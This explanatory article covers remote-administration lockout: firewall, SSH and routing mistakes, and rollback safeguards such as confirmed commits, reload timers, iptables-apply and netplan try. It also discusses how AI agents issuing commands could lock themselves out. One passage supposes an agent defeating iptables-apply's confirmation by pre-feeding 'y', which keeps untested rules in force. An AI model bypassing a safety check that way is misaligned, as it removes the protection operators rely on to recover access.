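# How operators avoid locking themselves out, and whether AI agents need the safeguards built into their tools

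## Why a change that cuts off its author is different from other mistakes

System administrators and network engineers manage most of their machines remotely, by logging in over a network and typing commands. Some of those commands change the network, firewall or login system that the session depends on, and a mistake in one can lock the operator out with no way to fix it remotely. Operators have long-standing precautions against this. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, now do some of the same work, and it is not obvious that they take the same precautions.

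### A firewall with one rule missing

An administrator who manages a rented Linux server over SSH, the standard encrypted protocol for logging in to a remote machine's command line, might decide to turn on a firewall, which admits or drops network traffic according to a set of rules. She uses ufw, the "Uncomplicated Firewall" that Ubuntu uses. Traffic arrives at numbered ports, and Raspberry Pi's *Firewalls using UFW* lists port 22 as the usual one for SSH. Every firewall also has a default policy for traffic that matches no rule. On a fresh installation, ufw is off and its default policy is to deny incoming traffic, according to Debian's manual page *ufw* (2023).

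An operator types `ufw enable`. Because she is connected over SSH, the tool prompts her to confirm, and she does. The firewall then loads its rules, none of which covers port 22. *Commands to allow SSH access in common firewalls*, a help page from the hosting company VPSDime, describes her situation: "there's no rule blocking you, there's just no rule allowing you".

According to the manual, enabling ufw can drop existing connections, so her session may freeze at once. But when Guenzel asked about a server reachable only over SSH, in *unlcear if ufw can be enabled on remote servers before allowing ssh*, another Ubuntu user, Doug Smythies, replied that the open session would survive because the firewall treats it as an established connection, and that only new connections would fail. If Smythies is right about her machine, she can still fix the mistake while her session is open, but she has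 no sign that her time to do so is limited. She closes her laptop, and when she tries to log in again an hour later, the server silently discards her packets and her screen shows nothing until the attempt times out.

By now she knows what went wrong, and one command, `ufw allow 22/tcp`, would fix it immediately. But the command has to run on the server, and SSH was how she ran commands there. Restarting the server from the hosting company's website doesn't help, because `ufw enable` also sets the firewall to start at every boot.

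Operators do cut off their own access. *ufw should detect if the command being given will cut off SSH*, an entry in Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad, opens with a chat log in which a user called kinema had typed `ufw default deny` over SSH and lost the session. Someone replied, "Trust me, you aren't the first one to do that." The exchange led to a request for ufw to warn anyone connected over SSH, which the developers have since marked as fixed.

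### What undo requires

Undoing a mistake requires a saved copy of the earlier state, or a record good enough to rebuild it, and someone or something still able to restore that state. An administrator who deletes a database that has no backup is still logged in but has nothing to restore. One who misspells a setting on a web server usually knows the old value and still has access, so she can fix it in a minute. The administrator whose firewall change cut off her own connection remembers the earlier settings but can't get back in to restore them.

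A *self-affecting change* is a change that can cut off the access of whoever is making it. *Lockout* is the loss of the access needed to reverse one's own change. These mistakes differ from others because the size of the error has almost no bearing on how hard it is to repair. One missing line can force an operator to file a support ticket or drive to a data centre.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail server that an operator could restore to an earlier snapshot, repair, and bring up to date by replaying the mail that had arrived since. Its designers put the undo system outside the service, with a storage layer beneath the operating system and a proxy between the server and its users, so that damage to the service would not disable undo. An administrator who reconfigures the SSH service she is connected through has no such separation.

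Whether a change cuts off its author depends on how the author is connected to the machine. Running `ufw enable` over SSH can cut off the person who typed it, but running it from a keyboard plugged into the server does not. Because the command is identical in both cases, reading it is not enough to tell whether it is dangerous. This is why the ufw developers made their warning depend on the presence of an SSH session.

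Networks add a further difficulty because engineers manage routers and switches through other routers and switches. Eckert and Behringer (2018), in *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity of Network Operations*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document, call this a circular dependency. Engineers must configure everything between them and a distant device before they can reach it, so they work outwards in an expanding ring. Later, any change to routing, forwarding, security or addressing along the way can cut off the devices beyond it. Ballani and Francis, in *CONMan*, count management's dependence on the same machinery that carries ordinary traffic as one of two fundamental flaws in how networks are built. Bless, in *How To Never Lose Control Over Your Network*, points to outages at Meta and the Canadian operator Rogers in which configuration errors also kept engineers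 out of the networks they needed for the repair.

### The usual routes to lockout

Troubleshooting guides are a good catalogue here, because their readers have already lost access.

- Firewall rules: a missing rule is enough, and so is deleting rules. On Linux, `iptables -F` clears every rule but leaves the default policy alone, so if that policy is to drop traffic, the administrator's connection goes too. The CentOS wiki has remote administrators set the policy to accept before they clear anything.
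- Addresses and routes: a machine with a new address, or without a route back to the administrator, may be running perfectly and still be unreachable. Extreme Networks' *VLAN or Trunk Issues* warns that an update can leave a switch unable to contact the cloud service that manages it.
- The SSH service: Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting SSH errors* lists an SSH server program that has stopped, one with a faulty configuration, and one that listens on a new port which the firewall does not admit.
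- Accounts and keys: SSH commonly identifies a user by a cryptographic key, and the wrong owner or permissions on the file of accepted keys will make the server refuse a valid one. Switching on OS Login, Google's central account system, makes a machine reject keys that worked before under the older arrangement.
- Name resolution and login servers: an administrator who reaches a machine by name loses it when the name lookup breaks, unless she has kept its numerical address. Where a central server checks passwords, its failure can lock everyone out. The firewall system pfSense falls back to local accounts in that case, but pfSense's *Troubleshooting Access when Locked Out of the Firewall* notes that this is no help if those accounts are disabled or nobody knows their passwords.
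- Reboots into a broken system: AWS's *How do I troubleshoot an EC2 Linux instance* names a new kernel that does not start, wrong entries in the list of disks to attach at boot, and faulty network settings.

A mistake that affects booting may not lock the operator out until the next reboot, long after the edit. In *Don't mount disk on EC2* (2026), an engineer describes adding one line to the list of disks that a rented Amazon server mounts at boot. The line referred to a temporary drive belonging to the physical host. The next day, after a stop and start, the boot process waited 90 seconds for a disk that was no longer there, then dropped into emergency mode, in which SSH never starts. A test login right after the edit would not have revealed the problem.

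Leaving one word out of a command can lock an engineer out of a network switch. A switch can carry several separate logical networks, called VLANs, over one cable, and it keeps a list of the VLANs allowed on each link. On Cisco equipment, the command `switchport trunk allowed vlan add 30` adds VLAN 30 to that list. Without `add`, the command replaces the whole list with VLAN 30, so an engineer whose own session travels over VLAN 10 loses her connection as soon as she presses Enter. A contributor to the Cisco Community forum thought almost everyone had made this mistake and wanted the switch to print a warning. On the Infosec Institute community forum, another engineer reported having blocked the version without `add` after too many outages, using the central system that controls which commands staff may run.

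### Management access and saved settings

*Management access* is the connection and credentials people use to administer a device, as distinct from the traffic the device carries for its users. It is *in-band* when it runs over the same network or service that the change may break, and *out-of-band* when it runs over a path that does not depend on what is being changed. The NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) refers to "an alternate communication path". Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025) lists maintenance that accidentally breaks connectivity among the situations where such a path is valuable. A complete second network is expensive, and Eckert and Behringer judged that smaller providers and most enterprises could not afford one. Operators therefore do much of their risky work in-band.

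Many network devices also keep two copies of their settings. The *running configuration* is the one in force now, and the *startup configuration* is the saved one that the device loads when it restarts. An engineer can change the running configuration and lose contact while the startup configuration remains intact. Restoring the earlier settings then only requires someone to restart the device.

There are three kinds of remedy. The first is a timer that makes the device reverse the change itself. Some routers offer a *confirmed commit*, which applies a change provisionally and restores the old settings unless the engineer confirms in time. Server administrators improvise the same thing. For example, contributors to the CentOS mailing list recommended scheduling a job to switch the firewall off after five minutes. The second is to order the steps so that there is always a way in, such as by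 allowing SSH before enabling the firewall and testing a new login while the old session is still open. The third is a separate path to the machine. This would have let the administrator with the firewall back in, since VPSDime gives its customers a console that works whatever the network rules are.

### Where the safeguard has to sit when the operator is an agent

An agent acts on machines through *tool calls*, structured requests that the model writes and a surrounding program executes. The appendix to *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) describes a typical run. A user asks the agent to connect a set of switches and give them addresses. The agent looks up the state of the network, proposes steps and asks the user to approve them. It then generates the configuration with one tool, checks it against a schema with another, corrects an error that the check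 finds, asks the user again and deploys the result. A schema check catches malformed settings, but it would not catch a firewall policy that blocks SSH, because such a policy is well formed.

An *MCP server* is a program that gives an agent a fixed set of tools through the Model Context Protocol. A *context file* is a text file of standing instructions, such as "allow SSH before enabling any firewall", that the agent's software loads into its prompt.

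A precaution can therefore reach an agent as text, through a context file or the manuals and forum threads in its training data, or it can be built into the tool or device, where it operates whether or not it comes up in the model's reasoning. Text may not be enough. Many help pages give the correct order of commands for ufw, but human operators had the same pages. The engineer who blocked the VLAN command blamed colleagues for not paying attention rather than for never having learned the rule.

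Lockout could also be worse for an agent than for a person. After a bad firewall change, the agent's next tool call times out, much as it would on a slow server, and the agent cannot walk over to the machine. If the agent runs on the server but uses a model hosted elsewhere, a rule that blocks outgoing traffic cuts it off from that model.

Developers of network agents are aware of the general danger. According to *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, few operators would let one act freely on a production network. The paper describes good practice as observing the network, changing it cautiously, checking the effects and correcting mistakes promptly. An agent that has locked itself out can't do the last step. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), the software around the agent saves a device's configuration before changing it and triggers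 a rollback if later checks fail. When a change affects the connection used to make it, the rollback works only if the restoring command can still reach the device.

The evidence for choosing between written instructions and built-in mechanisms varies in strength. Manuals and standards describe what a timer or console does, but not how often people use it. Outage reports and surveys show that the danger is real and how much harm it does, but their categories are broad. *Undo for Operators* cites studies that attribute roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error, and *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) calls misconfiguration a major cause of Internet outages, but neither counts lockouts separately. Reports of agents cutting off access prove that it can happen, but they cannot show how often it does, because nobody writes up the sessions in which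 nothing went wrong.

Controlled experiments cover only particular models on particular tasks, but they are the only direct test of whether an agent applies a precaution it has read about. Their results go out of date quickly because the models change every few months. The code and documentation of the tools that agents now receive show which precautions hold regardless of what the model knows. However, a safeguard built into a tool doesn't protect anyone who has switched it off. For example, `ufw --force enable` skips the SSH warning.

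## Timed rollback on routers and switches

A timer can make a router reverse a bad change automatically, so operators don't need a second path to the device or anyone on site. The older method on Cisco equipment is to set a timer for an ordinary reboot.

### Scheduling a reload

Commands on Cisco IOS, the operating system of many Cisco routers and switches, take effect as soon as the engineer enters them, but they change only the running configuration. A reboot, which Cisco calls a reload, discards any unsaved changes.

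Williams, a Cisco employee, posted a routine that exploits this on the company's forum, as a tip from Troy Rader of the University of Oklahoma:

1. Save the working configuration with `copy run start`.
2. Type `reload in 5`, which schedules a reload in five minutes.
3. Make the change.
4. Check that it works.
5. If it does, type `reload cancel`.

If the change breaks her connection, she can't type the last command. When the five minutes are up, the router reboots and loads the startup configuration, which returns it to its state before the change. The router doesn't need to detect the lockout, because it reboots unless someone with working access cancels.

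The first step matters because the startup configuration may be out of date. If a colleague changed the router's configuration last week and didn't save it, the reload erases that change along with the mistake.

*How to configure Cisco devices remotely* (2017) criticizes the reboot because the engineer has to wait for the router to come back and users lose their connections meanwhile. The reboot takes everyone behind the router offline, even when the mistake was in the management settings and might not have disturbed users at all.

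The routine fails if the engineer saves the bad configuration before the timer ends, which many people do out of habit after every edit. The router then reboots into the same mistake, and users have suffered an outage for nothing. The `reload` command can also lead to this error. According to Cisco's *R through setup*, the router prompts the engineer to save if she has modified the configuration. If she makes the change before scheduling the reload, she will see that prompt, and answering "yes" out of habit writes the untested settings to the startup configuration.

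She can also forget the last step and move on to something else once the change works. The router then reboots in the middle of the working day and loses the change, which she had not yet saved. Rader's tip ends with a warning to avoid distractions. The command `show reload` displays any pending reload, but she has to remember to run it.

Cisco built one precaution into the reload command. IOS rejects the command from a remote session if the router is not set to boot automatically, because the router would stop at a low-level recovery prompt that a remote user cannot reach.

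### The confirmed commit

A confirmed commit gives similar protection without the reboot. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), the standard also known as RFC 6241, sets out its rules. Programs use NETCONF to configure network devices. The program, or client, edits a *candidate configuration*, a draft that has no effect on the device, and then *commits* it, which makes it the running configuration.

An ordinary commit is final. If the client adds the parameter `confirmed`, the device applies the draft, keeps what it needs to restore the previous configuration, and starts a rollback timer. The timer runs for 600 seconds unless the client specifies another length. The change is pending until the timer expires or something else ends the wait. The *persist token* in the table below is an optional string the client can attach to the commit.

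| Event while the change is pending | Without a persist token | With a persist token |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming commit | Change becomes permanent, if the commit comes from the same session | Change becomes permanent, from any session that supplies the token |
| Another confirmed commit | Timer restarts, if the commit comes from the same session | Timer restarts, from any session that supplies the token |
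| Cancel command | Device restores the old configuration at once, if the command comes from the same session | Device restores the old configuration at once, from any session that supplies the token |
| Timer runs out | Device restores the old configuration | Device restores the old configuration |
| Session ends | Device restores the old configuration | Change stays pending |
| Device reboots | Device restores the old configuration | Device may restore the old configuration or keep the change pending |

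The operator confirms the change by sending a second commit without the `confirmed` parameter. The term "confirmed commit" is confusing because it refers to a commit that still needs to be confirmed. Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, proposed a clarification for readers who did not know the term from Junos, the operating system of Juniper's routers and switches. An engineer who takes "confirmed" at face value will consider the job done, and the device will remove her change ten minutes later.

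Hansford also explained what happens when a client sends several confirmed commits in a row. Suppose an engineer commits one change at 10:00, a second at 10:05 and a third at 10:12, each with the default ten-minute timer, and the third locks her out without ending her session. Each commit restarts the timer, so at 10:22 the device restores the configuration from before 10:00. She loses the two changes that worked as well as the one that didn't, but she returns to a configuration in which she had access. Once she sends the confirming commit, the device will no longer roll back automatically.

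The standard allows the confirming commit to carry further edits. Those edits become permanent immediately, without a timer or a test, so a client can confirm a good change and lock itself out with a bad one in the same operation. Nokia's SR OS departs from the standard by not allowing new changes in either the confirming commit or a follow-up confirmed commit. This rule is better for avoiding lockout because the engineer confirms exactly what she tested.

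If a device has a separate startup configuration, confirming a change does not save it to that configuration. The next reboot restores the old settings unless the client also copies the running configuration to the startup configuration. If several people are configuring the device, a rollback can also remove their changes, so Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration first to prevent anyone else from editing it.

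### Dropped sessions and reboots

By default, the confirming commit has to come from the session that made the change. If that session ends, the device restores the old configuration without waiting for the timer, so an engineer who loses her connection may get it back well within ten minutes. But the device has to detect that the session has ended. If a firewall rule silently discards her packets, the device gets no such signal, and she may have to wait for the timer to restore the configuration.

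An open session often survives a change that would block new logins, as the ufw example showed, so it doesn't prove that the operator can log in again. An engineer who has broken the router's password checking can still send the confirming commit from the session she already has open, and she won't discover the problem until she next tries to log in. She can catch it in time by opening a second session before she confirms.

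Some correct changes also end the session. If an engineer gives a router a new management address, she loses her connection to the old one, and under the same-session rule the router would undo the change. To prevent this, she can attach a persist token to the confirmed commit, reconnect at the new address and send the confirming commit with the same token. This also tests access better, because she can't confirm without logging in again.

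The token was added late, in the 2011 standard, together with the command for cancelling a pending change. *4741bis* (2009), a message to the working group that maintains NETCONF, describes the token as the outcome of a longer discussion that began with a proposal for a "verified-commit" procedure.

The 2011 text did not make clear whether a pending commit with a token should be rolled back after a reboot. It exempted such commits from rollback when the session ended, but the next sentence, about reboots, mentioned no exemption. In 2019 the working group's chairs proposed extending the exemption to reboots. Bierman (2019), in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, objected that the original text did not require a pending change to survive a reboot, and that a correction should not make existing devices noncompliant.

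Bierman also had a practical worry about clients that set a token and then disappear. Nobody else can cancel the change, so the only remedies are to wait for the timer or reboot the device. If pending changes survived reboots, waiting would be the only remedy, and the timer might be very long. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives a maximum of 4,294,967,295 seconds, about 136 years.

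But Kent Watsen, one of the chairs, said that some small devices may have to reboot to apply any new configuration. If a reboot always cancelled the pending change, these devices could never use a confirmed commit, and a bad change might leave them permanently unreachable.

Jethanandani (2019) submitted a correction in *RFC Errata* that July, and the standards body verified it in August. Under the correction, when the client has set a token, the device "MAY continue the confirmed commit procedure" after a reboot, so the choice is left to whoever builds the device. Operators who use tokens therefore have to find out what their equipment does. On some devices, if someone on site switches the router off and on again, it may come back with the bad change still in force.

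### Junos and Cisco IOS

On the Junos command line, the engineer types `commit confirmed`. According to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, the device checks the syntax, activates the change and prints a reminder that it will roll the change back in ten minutes. She can set a different delay, and `show system commit` displays the time left.

To keep the change, she types `commit` or `commit check`. Normally `commit check` only checks a draft for errors, but while a change is pending, it also confirms the change. A person or script that runs it just to check for errors could stop the rollback before anyone has tested the connection.

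Up to 32 people can edit a Junos device at once, and by default they share one draft. When any of them commits, everyone's edits take effect, so an engineer who tests a small routing change may also apply a colleague's half-finished firewall filter. She can avoid this by entering configuration mode with `configure exclusive`, which locks the draft, or `configure private`, which gives her a private copy.

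Cisco's timer starts when the engineer enters configuration mode, because IOS commands take effect one by one rather than in a single commit. In the example in *How to configure Cisco devices remotely*, the engineer first sets where the router will store backups, then types `configure terminal revert timer 2`. The router saves a copy of its running configuration, and she has two minutes to make her changes and enter `configure confirm`. If she doesn't confirm in time, the router restores the copy.

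The timer therefore starts at different points on the two systems. On Junos, an engineer can spend an hour drafting her changes before it starts, but on IOS it runs while she types, which leaves her less time for testing.

IOS also offers an idle timer, which triggers the rollback after a set number of minutes without activity. A consultant writing for LookingPoint prefers it because the rollback is postponed as long as the engineer keeps entering commands. If she loses her connection, the commands stop and the timer runs out. But the timer can also run out while she pauses to test the change. And it won't help if the change disrupts her users' traffic but not her own session, because she may keep typing and postpone the rollback.

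According to Cisco's *Configuration Replace and Configuration Rollback* (2011), the router restores the saved copy by comparing it with the running configuration and applying only the differences, in at most five passes, without a reload. The operator can trigger this immediately with `configure revert now`. The router needs enough free memory to hold both configurations. In very rare cases, it cannot remove a command without a reload and prints an error. A scheduled reload is slower and more disruptive, but it clears the entire running configuration.

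Documentation can also mislead. Cisco's description of a related command, `configure replace`, gives the time limit in minutes, but the accompanying example uses the value 120 and refers to seconds, so an engineer who expects to wait two minutes could wait two hours.

The timer can fail. Between 2011 and 2014, engineers on several IOS releases found that the configuration did not roll back when the timer expired, although `configure revert now` still worked. Cisco fixed the bug in release 15.4(2)T. Before relying on a rollback timer, operators should test it with a harmless change, such as a new hostname, and wait to see whether the old hostname returns.

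Support varies among other vendors. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* gives a default timeout of 300 seconds, half the standard's. A user's post in *TX1012-P-DC Configuration feedback* describes a "safe mode" on MikroTik devices that rolls back as soon as the connection drops. Palo Alto Networks was slow to add a safeguard. When Tom (2018) asked on its forum for an equivalent of the Junos command, the replies pointed to feature request number 204, and one customer noted how low that number was. Version 9.1 of the company's software added a check, but only of the connection to Panorama, its central management system. In 2022 another user complained that anyone running the firewalls without Panorama still had no protection.

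### How long to set the timer

The timer has to outlast everything the engineer must do before she can safely confirm. If *T* is its length, then

*T* > apply + settle + test + confirm.

A sample log in Juniper's documentation shows a commit that takes about four seconds. Suppose routing then takes 90 seconds to settle, a new login and a few tests take 60, and entering the confirming command and having it accepted takes 10. The total is 164 seconds, so a two-minute timer would undo a good change. A three-minute timer would leave the operator 16 seconds to spare, a five-minute timer 136 seconds, and the ten-minute default more than seven minutes.

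But a bad change that locks her out can last for about *T*, plus the few seconds the device needs to restore the old settings. If the change has also stopped users' traffic, a five-minute timer means an outage of about five minutes, and the default means about ten. If she still has access and can see the damage, she can reverse the change without waiting for the timer.

With a scheduled reload, the outage includes the time the router takes to boot. Suppose she types `reload in 5`, spends one minute on the edit and loses contact. Four minutes remain on the timer, and if the router takes six minutes to start, the outage lasts ten. On IOS with `revert timer 5` and the same minute of typing, the outage lasts about four minutes. But the typing also leaves her only four minutes for everything else, so she should add her typing time to the 164 seconds.

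Averages understate the harm of long timers. If one change in 50 causes a lockout that also stops traffic, lengthening the timer from five minutes to ten adds an average of six seconds of outage per change. Few people would notice six seconds, but they would notice the actual outage lasting ten minutes instead of five. It makes sense to set the timer according to what the change could break. A mistake in the login settings probably won't affect users' traffic, so a long timer does little harm, but a routing change on a busy link calls for a short one.

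The engineer can avoid the trade-off by using follow-up commits. She starts with a three-minute timer, logs in again once routing has settled, and then sends a second confirmed commit with a ten-minute timer for her slower tests. If the change locks her out immediately, she waits three minutes for the rollback, and if a later test fails, the device can still return to the configuration from before the first commit. Juniper notes that a client can postpone the rollback indefinitely this way.

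A timer of any reasonable length will miss some faults. An error that takes effect only at the next reboot, like the bad disk entry on the Amazon server, won't show up in any test she runs in those ten minutes.

### Forgetting, and the move to defaults

In February 2022, a member of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list asked how to undo a Junos edit that had deleted every network interface from the draft configuration. Jon Lewis replied that a coworker had once made the same deletion and committed it, and that another colleague had to fix it through a separate console.

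Kumari (2022), replying in *junos config commit question*, described a personal routine. Kumari compares the draft with the current configuration, runs `commit confirmed 5`, and starts an egg timer that beeps after three minutes. Kumari waits, presses Enter a few times to check that the connection still works, and commits. In the worked example above, the beep would come 16 seconds after the procedure should have finished, with two minutes left on the device's timer.

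Without the egg timer, Kumari *will* forget (emphasis in the original) to confirm the commit, and Junos will discard a good change. Junos beeps only after the rollback, and Kumari asked why it couldn't beep a minute earlier. DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, pointed out that the lost configuration is easy to recover. Junos records both the provisional change and the rollback as full commits, so `rollback 1` followed by `commit` restores it.

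Mike, another participant, had made typing errors on other equipment, and someone had to travel to a site hours away to regain control. He said such trips were no longer necessary "as long as you are using 'commit confirmed'".

A handful of people on a mailing list are too few to show how often engineers forget. But Kumari understands the mechanism, uses it habitually and still needs a gadget to finish the job, so unfamiliarity can't explain every lapse. Other engineers may not know about the mechanism at all. The LookingPoint consultant reports that most customers had never heard of the IOS feature, though a consultancy's clients may not be typical.

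Forgetting to start the timer is worse than forgetting to confirm, because it leaves the engineer with no protection. In *Schedule reload before configuring the router*, the networking writer Ivan Pepelnjak gives a short script he wrote for engineers who forget `reload in`. It runs on the router, catches any command beginning with `configure`, and offers to schedule a reload. If the engineer accepts, the script cancels any earlier reload, schedules a new one for 15 minutes later, answers "no" when the router prompts her to save the configuration, and reminds her to cancel the reload later. A simpler version for older routers schedules the reload without asking.

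The script itself can cause a lockout. If it contains a mistake, nobody can enter configuration mode to remove it, so the router has to be reloaded. If someone has already saved the configuration, reloading won't help, and the engineer has to use the router's password recovery procedure. Pepelnjak therefore advised testing the script in a lab and wrote a second script to remove the first.

One reader commented that people who keep forgetting `reload in` deserve to get burned, and another said the same of people who forget `reload cancel`. The script offers a more practical solution by showing a reminder at the moment of danger, but the engineer still has to remember to cancel the reload.

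Management software can take over both steps. Junos Space, Juniper's platform for managing many devices from one place, uses a confirmed commit by default for every change it sends to a device that supports one, so the operator doesn't have to know the feature exists. According to Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform*, the timer is ten minutes and an automatic check follows each change. The platform confirms the change if the check succeeds, and the device rolls back if the check fails or the platform loses contact.

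Several other vendors also offer automatic rollback for centrally managed devices, but they differ in how far they require it. In Cisco's *Edit deployment settings*, automatic rollback for firewalls is an option that the administrator has to select. According to a note on BugZero, devices managed by vManage, Cisco's controller for wide-area networks, roll back after five minutes even if the user has set a different time or turned the timer off. Devices from Versa Networks have two safeguards. One depends on confirmation from the management system. With the other, the device monitors its link to the controller and rolls back if it loses that link within 13 minutes of a change.

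Even a large, specialised operator can be late to adopt timed rollback. In 2022, a routing change took down 19 of Cloudflare's data centres and made them harder for its engineers to reach. In *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022*, Strickx and Hartman (2022) promised an automated "commit-confirm" rollback and wrote that it would have greatly shortened the recovery.

None of these vendors publishes figures on how many lockouts its default has prevented, so the case for it rests on the design. That case is persuasive for management access, because a platform that has lost contact with a device cannot confirm the change. It is much weaker for users, because an automatic check that looks only at whether the device is reachable and has the right settings will confirm a change that has cut off a whole office, provided the management connection still works. A program that sends the confirming commit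 without checking anything gets hardly any protection, since the device may accept the commit before the damage shows.

Automation also brings a problem that human operators rarely have, because a controller that still holds the bad configuration may send it again as soon as the device reconnects. Aruba's *Automatic Rollback Configuration* describes a safeguard against this. When a switch loses contact after a change, it returns to its last stable configuration and reconnects within ten minutes, and the controller then stops sending it changes. The administrator has to review the change that caused the disconnection before allowing the controller to send changes again.

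## Staged edits to firewalls, network settings and SSH on servers

A router usually keeps its settings in one configuration, so one rollback timer can restore all of them. A Linux server keeps its firewall rules, network addresses and SSH settings in different places, and different programs manage them. Only some of these programs have a rollback timer, so server administrators rely more on making changes in the right order.

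### Admit your own connection first

The rule for firewalls is to allow the administrator's own connection before setting the default policy to refuse. With ufw, that means running `ufw allow 22/tcp` before `ufw enable`. Hetzner's *simple firewall management with ufw* explains that rules have no effect while ufw is off, so the administrator can prepare the whole set and review it with `ufw show added` before any of it applies.

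The firewall rule that allows SSH has to match the connection the administrator uses. If her SSH server listens on port 2222, `ufw allow ssh` opens the wrong port. EDIS Global's *ufw uncomplicated firewall howto* tells administrators to review the rules for IPv6, the newer Internet addressing system, as well as those for IPv4, because a server may accept connections over both. It also shows how to allow SSH from a single trusted address, which is safer against attackers but locks her out if her Internet provider gives her a different address.

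With iptables, an older, lower-level Linux firewall command, rule order also matters. The firewall reads its rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that determines what happens to a packet. An SSH rule at the end of the list has no effect if an earlier rule drops all traffic. VPSDime therefore gives its customers a command with `-I`, which inserts the rule at the top.

To clear a firewall, an operator has to reverse the order used to set it up and change the default policy to accept before deleting any rules, because `iptables -F` leaves the policy in place. If that policy is to drop traffic, flushing the rules makes the firewall stricter by removing the exceptions that let the operator in. An operator who is already locked out and flushes the rules from a console still won't be able to get back in over SSH.

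The missing step is `iptables -P INPUT ACCEPT`, which sets the default policy for incoming traffic to accept. VPSDime calls it "the half people forget". A reset script that selivan (2024) published on GitHub runs it first, under a comment about avoiding an SSH lockout. `iptables -L INPUT -n | head -1` shows the current policy.

Help pages and script comments like these are informal evidence that people keep making the same two mistakes: enabling a firewall without an SSH rule, and flushing the rules of a firewall whose default policy is to drop traffic. They don't show how often this happens.

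### Why the test needs a new connection

Like ufw, most Linux firewalls let an open session continue under rules that would block a new login. An open SSH session similarly keeps its old settings after the server loads new ones, because the server runs a separate process for each login.

Suppose an administrator is moving SSH from port 22 to port 2222. She edits the SSH configuration but forgets to reload the server, which is still listening on port 22. She then applies a firewall with a default policy of drop and two rules:

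1. Accept packets that belong to an open connection.
2. Accept new connections to port 2222.

| What she does | What the firewall does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Types in her open session on port 22 | Rule 1 accepts the packets | The session works normally |
| Starts a new login on port 22 | No rule matches, so the policy drops the packets | The login times out |
| Starts a new login on port 2222 | Rule 2 accepts the packets | The server refuses, because no program is listening there |

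Her open session still responds as quickly as before, but if she logs out, nobody can get in over SSH on either port. She can fix the problem by reloading the SSH server while the session lasts, so she needs to notice it before she logs out.

An open session doesn't always survive a firewall reload. According to the *firewall-cmd* manual for firewalld, the firewall manager that Red Hat's systems use, an ordinary `--reload` keeps the record of open connections, but `--complete-reload` discards it and will most likely end them. A bad rule can therefore lock an operator out immediately or hours later, depending on which option she uses.

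A second terminal window doesn't guarantee a new connection either. Users can turn on SSH's `ControlMaster` setting to save time by sharing one connection among several logins. The firewall then doesn't apply its rules for new connections to the second login, and the server doesn't check the user's key or password again. The option `-o ControlPath=none` makes the client open a separate connection.

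A good configuration can also fail the test. Debian's manual describes a ufw rule, `limit`, that slows password guessing by refusing connections from an address that has tried to connect six or more times within 30 seconds. An administrator who keeps retrying can trigger it and conclude that she has broken something. An agent that opens a new SSH connection for every command could trigger it during ordinary work.

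### Firewall rules on a timer

For iptables, administrators can use a short script whose stated purpose is "a safer way to update iptables remotely". Its source, by Krafft and GW (2010), in *iptables-apply*, shows four steps:

1. Save the current rules to a temporary file.
2. Load the new rules, or run a command that sets them up.
3. Ask "Can you establish NEW connections to the machine? (y/N)", with the capitals in the original.
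4. Wait for one keypress. A "y" keeps the new rules. Any other key, or silence, restores the old ones.

The script rightly makes the administrator confirm that new connections work, but by default it gives her only 10 seconds, which is hardly enough to open another terminal, connect and enter a password. If she is in a hurry, she will be tempted to press "y" because she can see the prompt, but seeing it proves only that her old session works. Starting the script with `-t 60` gives her a minute to test a new connection.

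The script can't check her answer. This matters more for an agent, because many agents run commands without a keyboard attached. The script then receives no input and restores the old rules immediately, so even a good change never lasts. An agent could get around this by feeding the script a "y" in advance, which is easy on a Linux command line, but the new rules would then stay in force whether or not anyone could log in.

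The source also reveals some less obvious ways for the rollback to fail:

- The script deletes its saved copy of the old rules when it receives a hang-up signal, which programs get when their terminal session closes. If the administrator sees her test login fail and closes the original window before the time is up, the script may have nothing left to restore. She should leave the window alone until the rollback has finished.
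- Under its normal name, the script saves and restores only IPv4 rules. It handles IPv6 when she runs it as `ip6tables-apply`. If she has it run a setup command that changes both, a rollback undoes only half of the change.
- The rollback restores the rules in memory but doesn't touch the file of new rules that she loaded. If the server reads the same file at startup, the next reboot brings the mistake back.

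The manual by Krafft and GW suggests a way around the last problem for operators who generate their rules with a setup command. The option `-w` writes the rules to a file only after the operator has confirmed them, so a server that starts from that file uses rules the operator has tested.

firewalld has a runtime configuration and a permanent one, much like the running and startup configurations of a router. The manual recommends making changes in the runtime configuration only, testing them, and then saving them with `firewall-cmd --runtime-to-permanent`. If a runtime change locks the administrator out, a reboot undoes it. She can avoid the reboot by scheduling `firewall-cmd --reload` for a few minutes ahead and cancelling it once a new login works.

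firewalld can also put a time limit on a single rule. For example, `--timeout=20m` removes the rule after 20 minutes. This protects her if the rule blocks traffic, because access comes back when the rule expires. If she uses it on the rule that admits SSH, it does the opposite and closes the door behind her 20 minutes later. The option works only for rules that she adds. If she removes SSH from the list of permitted services, no timer will put it back.

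### Network settings on a timer

Ubuntu servers take their addresses and routes from Netplan, a program that reads a settings file and passes the result to whichever service runs the network. The usual command, `netplan apply`, applies the settings without any automatic reversal, while `netplan try` reverses them unless the operator confirms in time. According to Netplan's manual, `netplan try` waits 120 seconds by default, partly because some networks need over a minute to settle after a change.

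The operator confirms by pressing Enter in the session where she ran the command. Like the "y" in `iptables-apply`, this shows that the old session works but is little evidence that new logins will. Netplan also accepts confirmation through SIGUSR1, a signal that one program can send to another on the same machine, so she can log in again from a second terminal and send it from there. If she always confirms this way, she can't confirm a change that blocks new logins, just as an engineer using a persist token has to reconnect to a router before she can make a change permanent. An agent or script can also confirm this way, since it doesn't require a keypress.

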